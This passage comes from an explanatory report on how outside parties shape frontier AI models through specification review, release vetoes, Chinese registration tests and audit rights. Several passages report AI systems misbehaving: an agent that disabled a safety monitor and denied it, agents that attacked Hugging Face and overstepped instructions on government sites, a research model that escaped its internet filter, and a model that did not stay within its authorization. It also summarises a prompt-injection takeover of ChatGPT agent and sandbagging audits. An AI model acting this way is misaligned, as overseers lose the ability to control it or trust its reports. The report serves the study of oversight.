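The reviewers also considered risks that the survey did not cover, such as the use of looser rules for mass political manipulation. They were less likely to accept changes to rules with higher authority. OpenAI says the disagreements led to changes in the Spec, so the participants probably influenced the text. But the reviewers were also weighing product changes already under way, and OpenAI did not take the final wording back to the participants, so it is hard to tell which changes would have happened anyway.

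The companies' outreach in 2026 was less structured, and neither company offered the people it consulted a vote. By May, Anthropic had organized talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups (Anthropic, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, 2026). It hoped the talks "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviors it tests. In October, OpenAI asked the public where they disagreed with the balance in its new Spec (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

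### Meta's chatbot standards

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages. It defined the chatbot behavior that staff and contractors should accept when building and training Meta's AI products. On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported that the standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta changed the standards because of the report, although Reuters had no role in approving them.

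Meta had removed those passages earlier that month, after Reuters sent it questions but before the article appeared. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with company policy, but acknowledged that Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters had asked about. The journalists' questions very probably caused the deletion, since Meta's reviewers had approved the text and Meta removed it soon after Reuters asked.

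Later that August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and to avoid inappropriate romantic conversations with them. By then a US senator had opened an investigation, and 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about protecting children. The article's effect on this training is therefore harder to separate from the effect of officials who could investigate or sue. Reuters had no control right over Meta. It had leverage because publication would embarrass the company, and that leverage worked best on passages Meta could not defend in public.

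### Registration in China

The Chinese government has a formal right to keep a chatbot from the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must conduct a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The rules exempt AI that companies and researchers do not offer to the public in mainland China.

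A typical registration works like this:

1. The company checks its training data, prepares a list of forbidden keywords and sets of test questions, and tests the model.
2. It submits the results and supporting documents to the CAC's provincial office.
3. Officials review the documents and question the model themselves. They can ask for changes and another round of tests.
4. The provincial office sends the application to the CAC in Beijing, which makes its own review and registers the service if it is satisfied.

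An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the regulator's review the first time, for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked others in the industry for advice, adjusted the product and passed on its second attempt. The process took months. This is only one anonymous account.

Registration also affected when companies could release their chatbots. Baidu had offered Ernie Bot to a limited group since March 2023 and opened it to everyone on August 31, as the first approvals came through. Several other Chinese developers opened their chatbots at about the same time, probably because of the approvals. By November 2025, more than 600 services had registered.

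After a model is released, the 2023 rules require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. None of the purchasing terms or share rights described earlier requires retraining so directly.

### The test and its thresholds

China's current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It is formally voluntary, but companies that want to register have good reason to follow it because it sets out what officials expect. Of the 31 risks it lists, eight are violations of core socialist values, including incitement to overthrow the state and damage to national unity, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable answers in sensitive fields.

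A company needs at least 2,000 general test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks concerning socialist values and discrimination. It also needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. It then tests the model on random samples of these questions.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, inspected by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
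| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about China. The model has to discuss these subjects in a way that officials accept.

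A hypothetical chatbot gives acceptable answers to 930 of 1,000 general questions (93 percent) and refuses 12 of the 300 questions it should answer (4 percent), so it passes both of those parts. It fails the part on questions it should refuse, because it refuses only 282 of 300 (94 percent) and needs to refuse 285.

The company adds keywords to its filter and tests the chatbot again. The chatbot now refuses 291 of the forbidden questions, or 97 percent, but it also refuses 18 of the permitted ones, or 6 percent, because the filter blocks harmless history questions that contain the same words. That second rate is too high, so the chatbot fails again. The company must make the filter more precise or train the model to tell the questions apart. A test that limits both answers to forbidden questions and refusals of permitted ones can thus push a company from a crude filter toward changing how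 it trains the model.

Chance also matters in samples this small. A model that would refuse 94 percent of all forbidden questions has a little more than a one-in-four chance of refusing at least 285 out of 300.

### Political refusals in Chinese models

Chinese models refuse many more political questions than American ones. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics and repeated the test 100 times. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, they tended to write less and make more errors.

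These figures do not by themselves show that government rules caused the refusals. Chinese censors have removed much political writing from the internet, so a model trained on what remains may learn a one-sided account even if nobody instructs it to. *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that widely used training data contains text from China's state-coordinated media. When the researchers trained an open model further on such text, its answers became more favorable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also answered more favorably when asked in Chinese than in English.

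Pan and Xu compared responses in Chinese and English to help separate the effect of training data from that of developers' deliberate choices. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should behave much more like American ones in English, where more uncensored writing is available. But they still refused more questions in English than American models did, and the difference between Chinese and American models was larger than the difference between languages. This suggests that developers' choices mattered more than the training data, although a Chinese developer's English data may also differ from an American developer's.

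Naseh and colleagues found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was far more restricted on Alibaba's website than as a download. The weights were the same, so the training data cannot explain the difference. China requires companies to register services but not downloadable weights, so it makes sense for a company to put its restrictions in the service.

DeepSeek built its restrictions into R1's weights, mostly as stock answers, so outsiders had to retrain the model to remove them. The registration test would encourage stock answers because it penalizes a model for refusing too many questions about China, but DeepSeek has not explained why it used them.

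None of these studies separates the effect of registration from the rest of the state's influence. Chinese internet companies were already responsible for removing forbidden content before 2023, and the state holds special shares in some of them. Researchers could learn more by comparing the same service shortly before and after it registered. Strong evidence shows that Chinese rules as a whole affect what public chatbots will discuss. The evidence that registration alone has an effect is strongest for release dates, while the evidence for its effect on content rests partly on accounts like the one from Hangzhou.

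### From the text to the behavior

An outside vote on the Model Spec or the constitution would give less control than China's registration if the model did not follow the text. In early 2025 OpenAI's Spec already told models not to flatter users, so a party with a veto over the Spec would have found nothing to object to on that point. That April, an update to GPT-4o still made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later concluded that several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

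A model's behavior can still differ from what the document says. Constantin reports that, a week before OpenAI published the October 2026 Spec, the company disclosed that an agent had disabled a safety monitor and later denied doing so. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution.

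OpenAI gives four reasons for the gap:

- Training may not have caught up with a new version of the Spec.
- Training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it.
- No training can cover every situation that users create.
- A model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

An approval right could do little about any of these, because they arise after the text is final. The staff who choose the examples and rewards would keep much of the authority over how the model behaves.

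Outside researchers have tried to measure how far models depart from their specifications. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents. The researchers used the developers' models as judges, reasoning that a model should at least follow its developer's rules as judged by that developer's own model. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent.

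Specifications leave many cases open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflict and put them to 12 models. The models differed strongly on more than 70,000 of them. On requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most, those models broke the Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often as usual. AI judges also frequently disagreed about whether an answer complied. If a specification is that unclear, whoever approves it has left the decision to whoever trains the model, much as an incomplete contract leaves the decisions it doesn't cover to the asset's owner.

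Both studies tested models from 2025, and newer models probably do better. OpenAI's own tests show compliance improving over time, though the company notes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

Training methods can narrow the gap between the document and the model's behavior. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, a set of experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the model's own misconduct in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

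So the same approved text could produce quite different models, depending on how the developer taught it. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. The two accounts are compatible, because a method can work well in experiments on older models while a company still struggles to make a model's whole character consistent. Lindsey's remark deserves particular weight because Anthropic has more to gain from reporting that its training works.

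China's regulator avoids part of this problem by testing the model's answers, but the finding about narrow training applies there too. A company that writes its own test questions can train its model on similar ones, and the model may pass without behaving the same way elsewhere. Officials can make this harder by asking questions the company has not seen, as they reportedly do. An outside body that wanted real influence over Claude or ChatGPT would probably need a similar power to test the model and a right to delay its release if it failed.

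## The power to stop or withdraw a release

A veto over release is the power to stop a developer from offering a model, or to make the developer withdraw one it already offers. Unlike a vote on the specification, the veto gives its holder no direct say over how the model should behave.

### How a veto can change a model

A veto's effect on a model depends largely on how much each possible fix would cost the developer. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $30 million a week, but the model sometimes takes actions its users didn't authorize. Retraining it would take six weeks and delay $180 million in sales. A filter against the most dangerous actions would take one week and delay $30 million. Without a veto, the developer might decide the problem is tolerable and release the model at once.

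A safety body with a veto removes that last option. The developer builds the filter if the body will accept it, but retrains if it believes the body will keep insisting on retraining, because a six-week delay is better than never selling the model.

A developer facing a veto tends to make the easiest change the holder will accept, which is often a filter or an access limit. To get more than that, the holder must be able to check the result and must say what would lift the veto, since the developer would otherwise have to guess what to fix.

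### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has a committee that can veto releases. In September 2024 the company announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee with authority to delay launches. According to Peters, a reporter at The Verge, its members at the time were the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

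When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit. OpenAI accepted these terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The committee can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems."
- It can do this even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
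- In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' profits.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.

The power to require measures goes further than a plain veto. Before a launch, the committee could tell the company to add a filter or, in principle, to retrain a model. How much behavior this covers depends on what counts as safety. Kolter interprets the term broadly. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), he said the committee's concerns went well beyond existential risk, and the article gave the example of a chatbot that harms people's mental health. Even on that reading, the committee would struggle to justify halting a model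 for lecturing tobacco companies.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run, because the memorandum mentions halting only releases. The approval right might extend to training, since the committee also oversees safety practices in model development. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, says OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security."

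Sam Altman has authority over releases under the Preparedness Framework. The committee can block a release that he has approved, but nothing in the memorandum lets it force the company to release a model that he wants to hold back. Not For Private Gain found that by September 2026, OpenAI had still not updated the framework to reflect the committee's power under the memorandum.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

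California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state, including OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without his office's written consent, and he can take disputes over it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The nonprofit must notify him before making any material change to the committee's authority. It must also give him 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its power to appoint directors. He can hire experts to review those plans at the nonprofit's expense.

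Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has a different legal position because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under state law she represents the people it exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes them as "all of humanity." In return for not objecting to the restructuring, she required similar commitments, including the committee's power to halt a release. She later said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom," as quoted by Not For Private Gain.

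Neither agreement lets an attorney general order OpenAI to withdraw a model. The attorneys general can protect the committee's veto but cannot use it themselves. If OpenAI abolished the committee or moved Kolter onto the company's board, Bonta could sue for breach of the memorandum. He would have a much harder case if the committee approved a model that turned out to be dangerous, because he would then have to show that the directors had put something ahead of the mission.

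California's AI safety law, SB 53, also lets Bonta seek fines from developers that violate their own published safety rules. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated its rules by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Penalties could run into millions of dollars, but Bonta's office would not confirm that it was investigating (Fortune (2026)). Because a fine would come after the release that broke the rules, it could only deter later ones.

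### Two delays the committee requested

When OpenAI restructured, scholars and critics disagreed about whether the committee would use its power. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role." Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

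Kolter testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said the company had not pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee's power has changed release decisions. He was under oath, and Lopatto and Field also reported the formal delays in their coverage of the trial. However, Kolter had a reason to present the committee as strong, since Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. He did not publicly identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. It is also unclear whether OpenAI retrained anything or added safeguards in the meantime. The veto has therefore delayed releases, but there is no public evidence that it changed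 a model's behavior.

The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives take the committee seriously, or that the committee asked only for short delays that mattered little to them. The requests for information may matter more than they seem to, because Aghion and Tirole argue that real authority comes from information.

The committee depends on OpenAI for most of what it knows about a model. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company, not the committee. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff.

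### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped work or held back a model three times in less than two months.

| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Why | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks, disclosed August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | A break-in by its own models, and signs of critical hacking ability in Astra | Wider monitoring, stronger isolation and more alignment training |
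| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Frontier training with no live internet access |
| September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorization | OpenAI offered a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November |

During security tests, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27 staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required." OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. There is no public record of whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs, though OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

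On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra and would slow the model's development, as its Preparedness Framework required. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official told reporters that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. So the government learned of the decision after OpenAI had made it.

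The pause changed how OpenAI trains its models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company applied its main alignment methods at more stages of training, improved the rewards that discourage unsafe behavior, and trained models to be more honest about what they have done. OpenAI also extended automated monitoring to training and tests that had previously run without it. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers.

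OpenAI presented all this as its own choice and did not mention the committee. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood what its models could do and that the models met higher standards of alignment (Fortune (2026)). The Preparedness Framework did require a slowdown, but OpenAI wrote the framework and can rewrite it. Not For Private Gain says that the requirement to stop development at the critical level is missing from the Frontier Governance Framework, the narrower document that OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53. If so, Bonta probably could not have fined OpenAI under that law for continuing development.

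Accounts differ on what prompted the September pause. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing, on Friday, September 25, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*), which would suggest a response to public pressure. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report instead ties the pause to a separate escape on September 20, when a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI's November account also dates the start of the pause to September 20. If that date is right, the pause began five days before the disclosure, and the escape is the more likely cause.

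The model's kill switch had also failed during the escape. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would require whoever wants to continue training to justify it, whereas in June the staff who noticed the suspicious agents had needed a reason to stop.

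### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known case of a developer stopping a release because of how a model behaved. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and an agent that keeps trying when blocked may also be more likely to bypass restrictions.

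OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly. Neither report mentions an order from the committee or the government. The committee may have taken part privately, but the known facts suggest that the people who had tested the model held the real authority. Altman still had the formal power to release it.

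OpenAI may have delayed the model to make a show of restraint, since it announced the delay the day before its president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House meeting on AI. But the company's annual conference for software developers was also the next day, and a new model would have attracted attention there, so OpenAI probably lost publicity by holding it back.

Other developers also slowed releases without a committee like OpenAI's. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were offering some models to selected partners first and slowing other releases, though neither was stopping development. This makes it more likely that OpenAI would have acted as it did in August and September even without the committee's veto.

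### The US government's interventions

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Officials could use this access to examine a model, but the developer could still release it over their objections.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls usually restrict what a company can supply to foreigners, and they can cover those inside the United States as well as abroad. A company that serves the general public would find it very hard to comply without closing the service. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

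This is much stronger evidence of an outside veto than anything in OpenAI's case, because Anthropic was already selling the models and the government forced it to take them down. The effect on the models' behavior is much less clear, since it is not publicly established what Anthropic had to change, if anything, to get them back. In 19 days a developer can tighten filters, restrict access or do some further post-training, but it cannot build a new frontier model from scratch, so the returned models were at most modified versions of the withdrawn ones.

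OpenAI also gave way to the government on GPT-5.6, which it first released to a limited group at the government's request. The request probably changed who could use the model at first, though developers sometimes limit a release on their own, as Anthropic did with Mythos, reportedly with its trustees' encouragement. OpenAI is not known to have retrained GPT-5.6 to widen the release.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

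A license is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government's actions amount to a licensing system in practice. According to the article, a company can formally refuse a request to show the government a new model or limit its release, but refusing is hard now that developers know from June 12 that officials can take a model off the market.

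The government says the framework is voluntary, and the text of the order supports this. The order does not require developers to apply for approval or make it illegal to release a model without showing it to officials first. The government can also argue that two interventions do not show that every developer needs its permission.

Lawfare's description fits how the power works better than the government's does, at least for the largest American developers, because a company deciding whether to honor a request has to consider what officials could do if it refused, whatever the order calls the arrangement. Still, licensing systems usually publish their criteria and allow appeals, which tells developers what they need to change. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. If developers don't know the criteria either,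 the government's veto will mostly affect when and to whom they release models. Chinese developers, by comparison, can train toward published thresholds before they register a chatbot.

### The blocks on Grok

Several governments blocked Grok in January 2026 over a specific behavior, so the case is a useful test of whether a veto can change what a model does. From late December, X users had been asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

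xAI's first response was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers, on January 9. People could still make such pictures free of charge in the separate Grok app. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, Malaysia followed on January 11, and the Philippines did so later that week. On January 14 X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also blocked users from generating such images of real people in places where they were illegal.

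The blocks probably contributed to the second set of limits, but other governments were acting at the same time. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, and Bonta opened one in California on the day of X's announcement. Britain and the United States are more valuable markets for X than Malaysia, and Ofcom can impose large fines. The combined pressure almost certainly led xAI to impose the limits that month, since Musk had accused critics of looking for an excuse to censor X and the company had promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots.

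The terms for lifting the blocks connect them more directly to xAI's conduct. The Philippines restored access on January 21, after xAI promised to change the image tool. Malaysia did so two days later, after X added safeguards. Indonesia lifted its block on February 1 on condition that X keep to the measures it had promised, and said it would block Grok again if it found further violations. In each case the government named the behavior it objected to, and the company offered changes to regain access.

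xAI chose cheap changes first, moving from a paywall to filters and then to limits that depended on the user's location. None of these required it to retrain the model, and they did not work everywhere. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues, often telling it that the person in the picture had not consented. In mid-January it produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests, or 82 percent. In late January it still did so for 29 of 43, or 67 percent, although its public account on X had largely stopped posting such pictures. Competing chatbots refused the same requests. The reporters did not test Grok in the countries that had blocked it, where the filters may have been stricter.

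## Audit and testing rights

Anyone can send Grok a photograph, so Reuters could show that it still produced sexualized pictures. Its reporters could not read Grok's training data or find out what xAI's staff already knew. An auditor is an outsider whom a contract or law allows to see more than the public can. The word "audit" covers several rights.

| Right | What the holder gets | What it can detect | What it can miss |
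| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To information | Documents, test results, incident reports | Skipped tests, broken procedures, public claims that internal data contradict | Anything the developer never measured or wrote down |
| To test through an interface | Answers to the holder's own requests | Harmful answers, weak filters, dangerous skills the model displays | Rare failures and skills the model hides |
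| To inspect weights and training records | The model's internal numbers, its training data and code | Some hidden skills and goals, and the source of a fault | Faults that nobody yet knows how to recognize inside a model |
| To require changes | Power to order a fix, a limit or a withdrawal | Nothing without one of the other rights | |

Only the right to require changes is a power over the model. The others produce findings that someone else has to act on.

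### What different access reveals

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account of these differences in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. In their terms, black-box access means testing through an interface, white-box access means full access to the weights, and "outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

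An auditor with only an interface has to guess which requests will go wrong. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000. The chance that 5,000 random requests turn up no dangerous answer is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61.

Good auditors choose their requests deliberately, but they can still miss a failure that appears only when a prompt contains one particular phrase.

An auditor who has the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would raise or lower the chance of a forbidden answer, and use that to search for a prompt that produces one. The auditor can also retrain a copy to check whether a refusal hides a dangerous skill. Training records help trace a fault to its source, so the developer knows what to fix. Developers worry that outsiders might leak or steal the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises,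 or use an interface that runs their analyses without letting them copy the model.

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic supports their argument. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to give the kinds of answers that automated scoring systems were known to overrate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. All three teams with the weights and the training data found the objective, but the team with only an interface did not. The sample was small, and the training data supplied some of the best clues, so the experiment can't show how much the weights alone helped.

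Auditors with access to a model's weights may still be unable to tell whether it is deliberately doing badly on tests. Later in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of a similar game in which one team trained models to do this and another tried to tell them apart from ordinary ones. The second team could not do so reliably, even when it examined the models' internals, because its methods also raised false alarms about honest models.

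Most outside testers now get more access than an interface provides, but not the weights. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, which ordinary customers often cannot see. Raw reasoning may reveal, for example, that a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

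### From a finding to a fix

A finding normally goes through several steps before it changes anything. The tester finds and reports a problem, the developer decides how to respond, someone tests the fix, and publication or a penalty may follow. A case from 2025 shows how this works when the tester has no legal power.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, used early access to learn how the system worked, then tested the released product. OpenAI described the results that September.

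CAISI found two security flaws that OpenAI's staff first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with hidden instructions that take over an AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported this to OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day.

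The UK AI Security Institute did more retesting. From May 2025 it examined OpenAI's safeguards against the use of its models to make biological weapons, including those on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards and models trained not to refuse, let it see the reasoning of an internal safety monitor, and switched off particular protections so that it could study the rest. When the institute reported a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the system and the institute tested it again. The institute sent more than a dozen reports, some of which led to engineering fixes, while others led OpenAI to retrain a filter or enforce its rules differently.

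Neither the US nor the British institute could compel developers to cooperate. The US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release, but the agreements were voluntary. The British institute also relied on developers' cooperation, and TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with it only after releasing the model. Both institutes could ask for access, report what they found and recommend a fix, but they could not delay a launch, order a change or fine a company that ignored them.

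OpenAI's own staff had misjudged the danger of a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' accounts, so without CAISI the fix would probably have come later, perhaps after an attack. This is good evidence that testing reached a safeguard. The tester and the developer also wanted the same thing in this case, since OpenAI would surely have fixed such a flaw whoever had discovered it.

Anthropic reported a larger change that September. Both institutes had tested early versions of the filters that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 against misuse. One attack disguised a harmful conversation so that the filters missed it, and Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. These accounts come mainly from the developers, who prefer to publish problems they have solved. The changes were mostly to safeguards, and neither company reported that a government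 tester had persuaded it to alter a model's values or ordinary refusals.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build their successors, those successors may gain dangerous abilities before the developer's safety work can handle them. Outsiders can hardly measure the speedup from public releases, because staff may use a new model for months before customers see it.

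METR mainly used a right to information when it estimated how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They worked from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

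Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

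That number depends on the analysis, and other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

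METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, if the pace had doubled with AI, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace without it.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number for their own work. In informal polls they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project. A model's capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods might have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both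 researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to

√(research labor × experiment compute).

If computing power for experiments stays the same, labor must therefore grow by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 times because easy improvements run out sooner when research moves faster. The match with the polls is suggestive, but her model is very simple, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

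### Redactions and the August risk report

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

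Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. His reason for the redactions is serious, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could increase the danger that METR was studying. But readers then have to trust METR, which wants to keep its access to AI companies and acknowledged that criticizing redactions might reduce that access. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

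Access to Anthropic's private documents also let METR compare them with the company's public statements. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was accelerating progress by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

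The difference mattered because a factor of two was also a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

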